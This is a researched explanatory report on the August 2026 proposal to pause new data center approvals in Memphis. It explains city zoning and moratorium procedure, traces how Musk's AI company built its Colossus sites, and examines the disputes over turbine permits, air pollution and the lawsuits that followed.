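# The August 2026 proposal to pause new data centers in Memphis for one year

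## How Memphis approves buildings and what a moratorium changes

In August 2026, Memphis City Council chair Jana Swearengen-Washington and council members JB Smiley Jr. and Jerri Green proposed an ordinance to stop the approval of new data centers for one year. Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, already ran three data centers in the Memphis area. *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’* (Wittenberg, 2026) reported that Smiley decided to act after learning from social media that the company was building a fourth. The city had no rules for data centers, and the sponsors wanted the year to write them. On October 20, the council rejected a longer pause and passed one of 135 days, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*.

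A data center is a building that houses computers and the equipment that keeps them running. Data centers range from closets in office buildings to campuses, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the City of Charlotte, another southern city that paused construction. AI data centers are at the large end of that range. Training an AI model, or answering millions of users with one, takes many thousands of processors running at the same time, day and night. Nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, so the building also needs chillers, fans, pumps or evaporating water to remove the heat before the processors fail. More computing therefore requires more electricity and more cooling.

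Engineers measure this demand in megawatts, or millions of watts. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* equates 369 megawatts with the needs of about 300,000 homes, or about 800 homes per megawatt. Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative, used a ratio closer to 500 in an op-ed that Word In Black quoted. Homes in hot places use more electricity, which may explain part of the gap. By these ratios, a data center drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as roughly 50,000 to 80,000 homes.

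### Who decides what

The 13-member City Council passes ordinances, approves the city budget and makes the larger decisions about land. The mayor, Paul Young, runs the administration and can veto what the council passes. In May 2026 he vetoed an ordinance on labor disputes, as Dries (2026) reported in *Mayor Young vetoes council rewrite of impasse ordinance*, and the council let the veto stand.

Memphis shares its land-use rules with Shelby County, which surrounds it. The two governments adopted these rules, the Unified Development Code, one day apart in August 2010. A joint planning office, the Division of Planning and Development, takes applications under the code, and the Land Use Control Board holds hearings and makes recommendations. The city council decides the larger questions for land inside the city, and the county's Board of Commissioners decides them for land outside it. The county's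 health department separately issues air permits for equipment such as gas turbines.

The council can amend the shared code for the city alone. For example, a proposal on social service institutions that Memphis City Council (2025) listed for a final vote would have changed the rules only within Memphis. A pause passed the same way would cover only the city, so a developer could still apply for a site in the unincorporated county. Sarah Houston, who directs the environmental group Protect Our Aquifer, asked for a joint city-county ordinance for this reason, a request the Memphis Flyer reported in September.

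Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city-owned utility, supplies electricity and water. The council votes on its budget, rates and larger contracts. Memphis City Council's *City Council Meeting Agenda* (2026) for April 28, for example, includes a $12 million renewal for building and maintaining electric substations. MLGW buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company over which the council has no authority. A large data center therefore needs a connection from MLGW and enough power from TVA, as well as permission to build. A company can make progress on either the utility approvals or the permission to build while the other is still undecided.

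### From an empty lot to a building permit

If a company wants to build a warehouse-sized data center on an empty lot in Memphis, how the city handles the proposal depends mostly on the lot's zoning district. This is the category assigned to each parcel on the zoning map, and it determines what an owner may build there.

If the lot is in a residential district, the company has to ask for a rezoning, which is slow and public. Memphis/Shelby County's *Unified Development Code* requires one hearing before the Land Use Control Board and another before the council. The applicant must put up signs on the property 10 to 30 days before each hearing. Letters go to neighborhood associations and to every owner within 500 feet. If there are fewer than 25 owners within that distance, the planners widen the radius in steps until it includes 25 owners or reaches 1,500 feet. If more than a quarter of the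 letters within 500 feet come back undelivered, the notice is invalid and the city cannot proceed until it gives proper notice.

A small rezoning request followed this route in the spring of 2026. Elmington Capital Group asked to move 3.3 acres between Tully Street and Woodlawn Street from a residential district to a mixed-use one. The Land Use Control Board and the planning office both recommended approval. The request was on the council's agenda for a second vote in mid-April and a third and final vote on April 28. Under the text Memphis City Council published, the ordinance could take effect only after the council's chair signed it and the comptroller delivered it to the mayor's office.

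Memphis/Shelby County's *Unified Development Code* (2010) had three industrial districts: Employment, Warehouse and Distribution, and Heavy Industrial. If a lot's district already allows a use, the owner may build for that use "by right", which means that staff check the plans against the written standards and approve them if they comply, even if the council or the neighbors object to the project.

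The company in this example would start with a site plan, a drawing that shows where the building, driveways and drainage will go. Planning staff review it without a public hearing. Only if somebody appeals their decision do neighbors get letters and the Board of Adjustment, which hears land-use appeals, hold a hearing. Within seven days of deciding, staff send a copy of the decision to the applicant and put another in a file that the public may inspect. A neighbor who wanted to object would first have to learn of the decision from that file or from seeing construction begin.

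The next step after the site plan is the building permit, for which officials check the construction drawings against building, electrical and fire codes. The finished building then needs a certificate of occupancy before it can open, and the council is not involved in either step.

| Step | Who decides | Council vote | Public hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning, if the district does not allow the use | Council, after a recommendation from the Land Use Control Board | Three readings | Before the board and the council |
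| Special use permit, if the code allows the use only case by case | Council, after a recommendation from the board | One resolution | Before the board; before the council on appeal |
| Site plan | Planning staff | None | Only on appeal |
| Building permit | Building officials | None | None |

The council may still vote on matters related to a by-right project, including engineering plans for roads and other public works that the developer pays for, and the MLGW contracts already mentioned. But those votes concern a road or a substation, and they come too late and too piecemeal to settle whether a data center belongs on the site.

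SpaceXAI's buildings fit this pattern. The first went into a former Electrolux factory, in an area already zoned for industry. Hardiman noted in *Memphis City Council to consider data center moratorium* that all of Musk's existing local data centers stood in industrial districts. In October, council member Rhonda Logan called the zoning the only reason Musk was able to come to Memphis. The zoning does explain how such a building could arrive without a council vote on its location, but it was not the only reason, since the local chamber of commerce helped bring the company to the city and a data center needs more than land.

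Memphis chose this arrangement partly because it was losing development to its suburbs, and its planners thought hearings were part of the reason. Josh Whitehead, then the city and county's planning director, told Smart Growth America, for *Changing development codes to promote smart growth in Memphis*, that a builder choosing between two locations could see zoning procedures and hearings as "a disincentive". *Memphis Unified Development Code*, a short profile from the Community-Wealth project, gives another reason, which is that the old process was corrupt and politicized, and the new code confined politicians to setting policy through the map. Both are reasonable grounds for letting staff handle routine buildings, but they leave the council making its main decision about a site when it adopts the map, and the people drawing Memphis's industrial districts in 2010 were not thinking about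 AI.

### The three readings

The council has to pass an ordinance to change the map, the code or any other city law. In Memphis, an ordinance needs a majority in each of three separate votes, called readings. In Tennessee, a city's charter usually sets the number of readings, according to *Procedures for Adopting Ordinances*, a guide from MTAS, the University of Tennessee's advisory service for local governments. One reading is enough if the charter doesn't give a number, and the state's standard charters call for two.

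The third vote on an ordinance carries more weight than the first two. The council's agendas list first and second readings under the consent agenda, where a council normally passes a batch of items together without debate, and third readings separately. A member with doubts can let an ordinance pass twice, see what amendments are proposed, and still vote against it on third reading, so a lopsided first vote is weak evidence of how the last one will go.

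The council can also hold an ordinance, which postpones the vote to a later meeting. An ordinance on contracts for small businesses was on the April 28 agenda for its third reading after the council had held it seven times. Without delays, three readings take about a month. The data center moratorium had its first reading on August 18 and its second on September 1.

### What a moratorium stops

A moratorium is a government's temporary stop on accepting or approving applications for one kind of development. The Memphis proposal would have blocked site plans and building permits for new data centers, as Hardiman (2026) reported in *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall*. These are the two steps that staff handle alone. The council had no vote on individual data centers in industrial districts, but it could pass a law barring staff from approving any for a year.

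The effect on the imaginary company depends on how far along its project is. If it had only a lot and a plan, it would have to wait. If it already had its permits, it could probably keep building, because a moratorium normally doesn't apply to approved projects. A data center already in operation would carry on as before. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that when Indianapolis voted in August 2026 to halt new approvals through 2027, the halt did not affect three data centers that already had city approval, including a $2 billion campus on the site of a former Ford plant.

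Cities use moratoria because writing new rules takes much longer than filing an application. Suppose Memphis decided to require a minimum distance between data centers and houses. Someone would have to draft an amendment to the Unified Development Code. The Land Use Control Board would have to hold a hearing, with newspaper notice at least ten days ahead, and the council would have to hold another and vote three times. This would take months even if everybody agreed on the distance. A developer who heard about the plan could apply under the old code that same week and ask staff to approve the project by right. Approval might then give the developer a vested right, which is legal protection against rules the city adopts later. Announcing stricter rules without a pause can therefore prompt developers to apply before those rules take effect.

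A moratorium closes most of that gap. In Memphis, though, it is an ordinance that needs three readings, so developers still get about a month's warning. Seattle's council dealt with this delay by passing its pause as an emergency measure written to take effect immediately.

*City Council talks data center pause and votes on new MATA board* (Dries, 2026) reported that the Memphis sponsors meant to spend the year writing data center standards into the Unified Development Code. Smiley complained that the city had no rules on how close a data center could be to schools and neighborhoods, or on how much noise it could make. Other cities had similar gaps. Bloomberg Government's *Birmingham Vote on Data Center Pause Highlights Search for Rules* reported that Birmingham, Alabama, classified data centers as a type of office when it began to consider a pause. In New Orleans, the City Council asked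 its planners to define the use, propose noise and safety standards, and work out which districts should permit data centers outright and which should allow them only conditionally. For Memphis, the choice between permitted and conditional use may matter more than any noise limit, because if the code made a large data center a special use, every new one would need a hearing and a council vote, even on industrial land.

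Writing new rules can take longer than a city expects. Charlotte paused data centers for 150 days from June 8, 2026, with half the time for studying their effects and half for drafting changes to its code. In late October its council extended the pause to as late as October 18, 2027. State law and the courts limit how long a city can extend a moratorium. The Memphis council's attorney, Allan Wade, told members in September that they could not continue one indefinitely, but that they would not need to, because the city could lift the pause once it had rules in place, even before the year was up.

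## June 2024 to June 2026: how Musk's company built three data centers

Musk's AI company, then called xAI, launched in July 2023. It wanted a very large cluster of processors quickly to train its chatbot, Grok. Musk has said that building a data center from scratch could have taken up to two years, so the company looked for a vacant factory with heavy power lines nearby. It reportedly considered eight locations around the country, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. Each of its three data centers in the Memphis area began in an existing industrial building. This saved construction time, and in Memphis it also meant the land was already zoned for industry.

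### Colossus 1: a former Electrolux factory

The factory stands at 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, in an industrial part of southwest Memphis. Electrolux made home appliances there until 2022. Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee firm that renovates industrial buildings, bought it for $35 million in December 2023, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*. Phoenix then leased it to xAI. The main building covers 785,000 square feet, about 13 football fields, on 217 acres. It came with a cooling tower and heavy electrical feeds.

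The Greater Memphis Chamber, a privately funded nonprofit that promotes local business and leads the region's economic development, recruited xAI. Its chief executive, Ted Townsend, said in the project's press release, *VELOCITY MEETS POTENCY* (2024), that the Chamber's staff had found solutions and rallied partners "in less than three weeks". According to The Daily Memphian's *The Early Word*, xAI had no communications team, so the Chamber worked directly with the company's leaders, under some confidentiality rules.

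The Chamber announced the project on June 5, 2024, when construction had probably already started. *Colossus 1*, a profile by the research group Epoch AI based on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, dates the first work to April 24, when a new road appeared on the site. Musk later wrote that the job took 122 days and ended over Labor Day weekend, which would put the start around the beginning of May. In its release, the Chamber nevertheless called the project "pending approval" by TVA, unnamed "governing authorities" and EDGE, the local agency that grants tax breaks.

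At the press conference, Townsend refused to say where the data center would be, citing "global security concerns". Mayor Young and representatives of TVA and the city-owned utility, MLGW, already knew about the project, but the council did not. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, whose district includes the factory, learned about it from the evening news. Other members said they had heard the night before or the same day, according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024). MLGW's spokeswoman confirmed that its officials had signed nondisclosure agreements. In the Chamber's release, Shelby County Mayor Lee Harris credited the county health department and the joint planning office with "a significant role".

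Companies often ask for confidentiality while they compare sites. If a project then needs a rezoning or a tax break, the plans become public at a meeting, usually with time left to object. xAI needed no rezoning, and it chose not to ask for a tax break, although companies in Memphis typically negotiate cuts of as much as 75 percent in their property taxes. That choice removed the EDGE review that the Chamber had listed as pending. ProPublica, working with the Memphis newsroom MLK50, reported in 2025 that without a request for incentives the project wasn't subject to review by government bodies or elected officials. xAI may have skipped the tax break partly to save time, since it planned to open within months.

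The Chamber kept working for xAI after the data center opened. It set up a five-member team to provide what it called "round-the-clock concierge service", managed the company's publicity and hosted at least 12 invitation-only meetings, but none open to the public. In June 2025 it mailed residents a card with the logos of nine agencies that it said had oversight of the site. Two of them, MLGW and the state environment department, told reporters that they had no authority over the facility. Bobby White, the Chamber's head of government affairs, conceded that he had used the word "regulatory" loosely. He also argued that xAI had followed the existing rules and that critics who wanted companies to behave differently would have to change the policy, which is roughly what the council sponsors tried to do a year later.

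The electricity did require a public decision, which came after Colossus 1 opened. MLGW could supply 50 megawatts at first, and xAI wanted 150. TVA's board must approve any load above 100 megawatts, according to the Memphis Flyer. The board approved the full 150 on November 7, 2024, at a meeting in Murray, Kentucky (WKMS, *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*, 2024). E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’* described this as the last major regulatory hurdle for that amount of power. By then, Colossus 1 had been running for two months, partly on temporary gas turbines mounted on trailers. The Shelby County Health Department said it had no permitting authority over mobile generators that stayed in one place for less than a year.

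xAI continued to add computers faster than the utilities could add power. MLGW was still working to meet the company's first requests when xAI announced an expansion, reported Mathews (2025), in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty*. By February 2025 the processors and related equipment could draw about 278 megawatts, by Epoch AI's estimate, or nearly twice what TVA had approved. Turbines had to make up much of the difference. xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit to keep 15 permanent turbines at the site, and the health department granted it on July 2.

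### What reached the City Council

In early 2025, xAI asked the council to sell it 13 acres of city property at 2685 Plant Road, where it planned to build an $80 million plant that would clean wastewater for reuse in cooling. The plant would serve a TVA power station, a Nucor steel mill and Colossus 1, so that all three could draw less from the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water.

Skepticism on the council stopped the first attempt to sell the land to xAI in early February, according to Hardiman in *City Council approves land sale to xAI*. The council approved the sale later that month and voted again on March 18, 9 to 1 with one abstention, as The Tri-State Defender reported. The price was $820,000 for part of a 65-acre parcel that the city had bought for $200,000. Protect Our Aquifer supported the deal. Cooper-Sutton cast the only vote against it, arguing that residents near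 the site had a right to answers "before the fact". Jerri Green and Jana Swearengen-Washington, who would sponsor the moratorium in 2026, both voted for the sale. JB Smiley, the third sponsor, is not among the 11 members whose votes the newspaper listed.

This vote gave the council limited leverage. Brent Mayo, an xAI executive, told members that the company could put the plant on land it already owned but preferred to go through the public process. The sale agreement let the city buy the land back for $1 if xAI failed to make significant progress, according to WREG, a Memphis television station. But local officials never secured a binding agreement that xAI would finish the plant. In 2024, the heads of MLGW and the Chamber had described the company as "verbally on the hook" for it. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) quoted that phrase in a letter to Musk after construction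 stopped in April 2026.

The city also adopted an ordinance that reserves a quarter of the property tax from the company's facilities for projects in nearby neighborhoods. Neither that ordinance nor the land sale let the council decide whether a data center should open, where it should go or how large it could become.

### Colossus 2: a warehouse in Memphis, powered from Mississippi

In late February 2025, contractors were cutting down pines around an empty warehouse at 5420 Tulane Road, in the Whitehaven neighborhood on the Mississippi state line. Hardiman recalled in *Colossus* that the public didn't yet know what the building was for. On March 7, the Chamber announced that xAI would use the warehouse for a second data center. On the same day, property records showed an xAI affiliate taking over several parcels on the street for almost $80 million, WREG reported.

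The warehouse has about a million square feet of floor space. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the two adjacent sites that came with the warehouse at 100 acres in total. The purchase covered 5408, 5414 and 5420 Tulane Road, according to Hoodline's *Elon Musk's xAI Expands Memphis Presence with $80M Acquisition* (2025), so it included the address where Musk would later put a fourth data center. The land was zoned industrial, so the council again had no vote on the location.

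xAI built quickly here too. On August 22, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site, enough for roughly 200 megawatts of computing. They compared this with a project by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI that took 15 months to reach the same stage. SpaceX later told investors in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document for its stock offering, that the first cluster came online in 91 days, against 122 for Colossus 1.

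The warehouse had no turbines beside it to power the chillers. On the day of the announcement, Surrett and Hardiman expected the power to come from a TVA gas plant a few hundred yards away (*XAI building new data center in Whitehaven*, 2025). xAI instead generated its own. The Daily Memphian's *Elon Musk’s xAI buys former power plant in Southaven* (2025) reported that an affiliate called MZX Tech bought the site of a former Duke Energy power station in Southaven, Mississippi, in July 2025. The parcel covers 114 acres, according to SuperTalk, and is just over a mile from the data center.

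Within weeks the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality allowed the company to run gas turbines in Southaven for up to 12 months without an air permit while it planned a permanent plant, according to local reporting quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven*. Many of the turbines came through a joint venture with Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a turbine rental company. Power lines carry the electricity north across the state line, and large batteries beside the data center help manage it. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of up to 1.2 gigawatts (Oladimeji, 2026, *Musk’s xAI Approved for 41 Natural gas Turbines in Mississippi*).

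The company turned to turbines because the grid couldn't deliver enough electricity as soon as the company wanted it. The reason for putting them in Mississippi is less certain. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI was "possibly" seeking faster approval. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues attribute the choice to opposition in Memphis and note that the Chamber had said in May 2025 that no turbines would be placed in the city.

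Mississippi's 12-month allowance probably wasn't enough by itself to attract the company, because Shelby County had treated the first site's turbines in much the same way. But the county's approach was under growing pressure by mid-2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, had found 35 turbines on flights over Colossus 1 and was threatening to sue. In Southaven, a state regulator explicitly allowed the company to start on the site of a former power station. Local opposition therefore seems to have led the company to put the generators about a mile farther south, but it didn't stop the data center they were meant to power.

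The border also divided responsibility for the project between Memphis staff, who handled the building, and Mississippi regulators, who handled the power plant, although the building and plant work as one facility. SpaceX told investors that Colossus 2 can run entirely on its own gas plant. A Memphis moratorium might affect the next building on Tulane Road, but it would not affect the turbines in Southaven.

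### The Southaven data center

The company put its third data center in Mississippi as well. Musk announced on X on December 30, 2025, that xAI had bought another building and that its computing capacity would reach almost 2 gigawatts. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) cited a report by The Information that the building adjoins Colossus 2 on the Mississippi side. The data center, which Musk calls Macroharder (also written MACROHARDRR), occupies an 810,000-square-foot warehouse.

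The Mississippi Governor's Office announced the project on January 8, 2026, in *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven*. Governor Tate Reeves called it the largest economic development project in Mississippi's history. xAI expected to begin operations in February. The permanent turbines at the old Duke Energy site would power both this data center and Colossus 2.

In Southaven, xAI did take incentives. The Mississippi Development Authority exempted its computing equipment and software from sales and use tax, and the City of Southaven and DeSoto County signed fee-in-lieu agreements, which replace ordinary property tax with negotiated payments. More public bodies therefore had a formal role in the Southaven project than in either Memphis project, but it wasn't much more open. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, signed a nondisclosure agreement a few days before the announcement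 and couldn't discuss the project publicly until the company had revealed it. Jerome told Scientific American that xAI had done nothing illegal, and advised other cities to check their zoning before inviting companies in.

### How large the sites had become

Musk's figures for the sites tend to describe what he expects to have, so Epoch AI's estimates are a better guide to what was running. Epoch AI measures computing capacity by how many Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would do the same work. Its power figures cover the computing equipment but not cooling, so each site draws more power in total.

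| Site | Estimate updated | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | June 16, 2026 | 276,000 | 340 megawatts | $12.9 billion |
| Colossus 2 | August 12, 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 megawatts | $35.8 billion |
| Colossus 2, projected for early 2027 | August 12, 2026 | 1,824,000 | 1,531 megawatts | $58.0 billion |

By the ratios in the previous section, about 470,000 to 760,000 homes use 946 megawatts. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 239 megawatts in January 2026 and 490 in April, before it nearly doubled again by mid-June. SpaceX told investors that the two sites total about 1,000 megawatts, which is between Epoch AI's combined figures for April and June.

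The projected increase depends on a third building at the Colossus 2 site, whose roof was half finished in June. None of this growth required a new land-use vote.

### A new owner and an outside customer

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). The AI business, which became SpaceXAI, was then still a tenant at Colossus 1. In May, a SpaceX affiliate bought the property from Phoenix Investors for $185 million, according to CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026). The price was more than five times what Phoenix had paid for the property and a 580-acre parcel less than three years earlier.

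On May 6, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) announced that Anthropic, the AI company whose Claude chatbot competes with Grok, would get access to Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* said the deal covered all of the data center's computing capacity, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 processors. SpaceXAI had moved Grok's training to Colossus 2.

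The companies didn't give a price at first. Two weeks later, SpaceX's filing for its stock offering, quoted by Willison (2026), put it at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower payments in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramped up. Either side can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. Hardiman, in *Anthropic paying $15B a year to rent Memphis data center from SpaceX*, treated this as the rent for Colossus 1. But the filing describes capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and Scientific American put the total at about 325,000 processors. If so, roughly 100,000 of them are on Tulane Road, and Colossus 1 alone rents for less than $15 billion a year.

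Even with that correction, the agreement gave SpaceXAI a strong reason to keep building around Memphis. The company could now sell computing capacity that Grok didn't need, and the income from another data center would depend partly on how soon it opened.

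## What was known by August 2026 about air, noise, water, power and taxes

The gas turbines drew most of the complaints about SpaceXAI's data centers, and by August 2026 they were the best documented part of the company's operations around Memphis. Lawsuits and a state order had made a complete list of the Southaven turbines public. The turbines' effect on the air was harder to establish because no government monitor was close enough to measure it. Residents had mostly estimates and promises about water, power and taxes.

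### Turbine counts

A gas turbine burns natural gas to spin a generator. The heat makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx). One of these, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs and can aggravate asthma. NOx also helps form ozone in sunlight. Over several hours, some of it turns into fine particles that people may breathe in far from the source. The usual remedy is selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to convert roughly 90 percent of the NOx in the exhaust to nitrogen and water.

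Colossus 1 had 35 temporary turbines by the spring of 2025. TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* put their combined capacity at 421 megawatts and their potential emissions, based on manufacturers' data, at 1,200 to 2,000 tons of NOx a year. In April 2025, Mayor Young said that the turbines were a backup and that only 15 were in use. Environmental groups used a thermal camera and found 33 giving off heat. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *How come I can’t breathe?* that none of the turbines had the pollution controls that federal rules typically require. The county's July 2025 permit for 15 permanent turbines required selective catalytic reduction, which lowers NOx emissions. An attorney at the Southern Environmental Law Center told Scientific American that the temporary turbines left Memphis at about the time similar machines began to appear in Southaven.

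On August 18, 2025, a consultant for the company told Mississippi regulators that it planned to have 16 temporary turbines in Southaven, according to a court exhibit cited by House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats. By August 29, the company had 18. The counts below come from the inventory in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), which lists arrival and removal dates for every unit.

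| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Of these, with SCR |
|---|---|---|
| August 29, 2025 | 18 | 7 |
| January 6, 2026 | 27 | 14 |
| June 10, 2026 | 60 | 14 |
| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 14 |
| August 31, 2026 | 58 | 14 |
| January 1, 2027 (scheduled) | 42 | 0 |
| July 15, 2027 (scheduled) | 0 | 0 |

Every turbine the company added after January 6 lacked SCR. These units instead inject purified water to cool the flame, which leaves much more NOx than SCR does. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a satellite study from November, estimated about 0.46 kilograms of NOx per megawatt-hour for units without SCR and 0.04 for units with it. SuperTalk quoted a company statement that its mobile turbines "use advanced emission control technology", which is a fair description of 14 of the 69.

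The turbines also emit carbon dioxide. WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, reported in July that the Southaven turbines would release 7 to 8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, more than any power plant in TVA's seven-state region except the Cumberland coal plant. The Southern Environmental Law Center calculated that figure by assuming that every turbine runs all the time. That assumption overstates emissions, but the fleet also grew after the calculation.

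### The exemption for temporary equipment

The Clean Air Act requires a large stationary source of pollution to have a permit before anyone builds or runs it. Vehicles and other mobile sources come under separate rules. On July 29, 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company in writing that a turbine on a trailer counted as a mobile source if it stayed on the site for twelve months or less. The limit applied to each turbine separately, so a company that kept bringing in new ones could run a large power plant without that permit for well over a year. By July 2027, the Southaven fleet will have been there for nearly two years.

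The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) contradicted this reading in January 2026, when it wrote in a new rule for turbines that it had always regulated them as stationary sources, "even those that may be portable". The rule sets a looser emission limit for turbines that stay in one place for up to two years, but that limit is not an exemption from permits. The EPA then left enforcement to others. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, told WPLN in July that Mississippi's own agency was the permitting authority in Southaven.

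In June 2025, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, threatened to sue over Colossus 1. It began its Southaven case on February 13, 2026, by sending a *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). The law makes private plaintiffs wait 60 days after such a notice, and the NAACP filed its complaint on the 60th day, April 14. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) incorrectly dates the lawsuit to February, when the NAACP sent the notice.

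In its complaint, the NAACP asked the court to shut the plant down until the company had permits and pollution controls, and to fine the company for each day of violation. The complaint covered the 27 turbines on the site at the time of the February notice, but the company had added ten more by the day of the filing, according to the state's inventory. The original 27 could emit more than 1,700 tons of NOx a year, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP. By July, WPLN reported, the company's own emissions data implied about 4,400 tons for 59 turbines, and an analyst at the Environmental Integrity Project estimated 5,300. Figures like these are usually what turbines could emit if they ran nonstop.

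On June 15 the Department of Justice, in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asked the court to let the government join the case and then to dismiss it. The department argued that the suit threatened AI innovation and national security, because the military used Grok. A Pentagon official said under oath that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon was also a customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million.

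The court had not ruled on any of this when the Memphis council took up the moratorium. It rejected the government's request on October 20 and the company's motion to dismiss on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), drawing on CNBC, quotes Judge Debra Brown's conclusion that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air quality plan. That undercuts the company's main defense, but the ruling only allowed the case to continue and did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

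### Mississippi's removal order

The first turbines were due to reach their twelve-month limit in early August 2026. On July 30, Mississippi signed the agreed order with the company's affiliate MZX Tech. Broadband Breakfast quoted the company as calling the order "a fixed removal timeline for all 69" turbines, with the last to be removed by July 14, 2027.

The order mostly kept the existing timeline. For all 55 turbines without SCR, it set retirement dates twelve months after arrival, as the 2025 letter already required. It also barred the company from bringing in more turbines and required a report every two weeks on which units had shut down. In return, the state agreed that the company had not violated Mississippi's permitting rules. The state also let 13 of the turbines with SCR stay past twelve months, some by as much as five months (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary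 xAI turbines*), because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant.

The order requires emissions tests only for the 14 turbines with SCR, the ones least likely to cause a problem. Those 14 are all due to leave by December 31, so from January 2027 until the last removals in July, every remaining turbine will lack SCR. Environmental groups told the Memphis Flyer that the agreement would let illegal pollution continue for another year. The company met the first deadlines. *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026) reports that 11 turbines were gone by August 31, and the inventory lists 11 units due out that month, all without SCR.

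### Why the air studies disagree

South Memphis had gone without a government air monitor for more than a decade, according to Stephenson (2026), in *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed*. The county health department planned to reopen one in June 2026. In the meantime, several groups studied the air using models, satellites and cheap sensors. Their results seem to contradict each other, mostly because they covered different sites, pollutants and numbers of hours.

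The most reassuring results concern Colossus 1. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis used an EPA-recommended model to calculate how the emissions xAI had reported to the county would spread to Boxtown, the nearest neighborhood, and Riverview, farther northeast. The model predicted that fine particles would rise by about 1 percent and that nitrogen dioxide would stay well below national standards. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles after the data center opened. The model's predictions rely on xAI's emissions figures, so they can't show whether those figures are correct. TIME reported that Chunrong Jia, a University of Memphis professor who presented modeling of the turbines in April 2025, conceded that it carried "huge uncertainty" for this reason.

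The city hired a lab to sample the air in Boxtown, in Whitehaven and at City Hall downtown on June 13 and 16, 2025. It announced that the lab had found "no dangerous levels" of pollutants, but cautioned that the results were a snapshot (MLK50, 2025). Critics pointed out that the lab hadn't measured ozone and had put its equipment against walls and under stairs, where air may not circulate freely.

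The sampling was also too insensitive to detect small changes. Nitrogen dioxide in every sample was below the smallest amount the lab could reliably report, around 20 parts per billion. The EPA's limit for a yearly average is 53. The sampling was therefore good evidence against a dangerous average on those two days, but it could not have detected a rise from 8 parts per billion to 14. Batbaatar and colleagues cite a two-day lab campaign in June 2025 as confirmation of their model. This was apparently the city's sampling, so the two reassuring results are less independent than they seem.

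At TIME's request, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide over South Memphis before and after June 2024. After they adjusted for weather, the average had risen by 3 percent. Peak readings had risen by 79 percent around the data center and by 9 percent in Boxtown. Large peaks can occur with little change in the average because a plume from a group of turbines is narrow and moves with the wind. A neighborhood can have ordinary air for days and then high pollution for an hour. These short peaks matter for people with asthma. But the 79 percent figure compares the single highest hourly values, so one unusual hour can change it a lot. Fu and Sun also thought that a nearby TVA gas plant, which was running more, had contributed.

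From November 2025 to March 2026, community groups measured fine particles with small PurpleAir sensors hosted by residents at three sites in and around South Memphis. Average levels exceeded the EPA's annual limit of 9 micrograms per cubic meter at all three and topped 15 in the Westwood and Whitehaven area. The health department objected that such sensors don't meet federal standards. The researchers answered that they had tested theirs beside official monitors for a month. Still, the comparison is between four winter months and an annual limit, and the sensors can't distinguish turbine exhaust from pollution from traffic or a refinery. In Southaven, Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the plant, put up three sensors with the same limitation. They showed fine particles above the daily standard about a third of the time. The sensor data are good reason to think the air was bad, which Batbaatar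 and colleagues also believed, but they provide little evidence of who was responsible.

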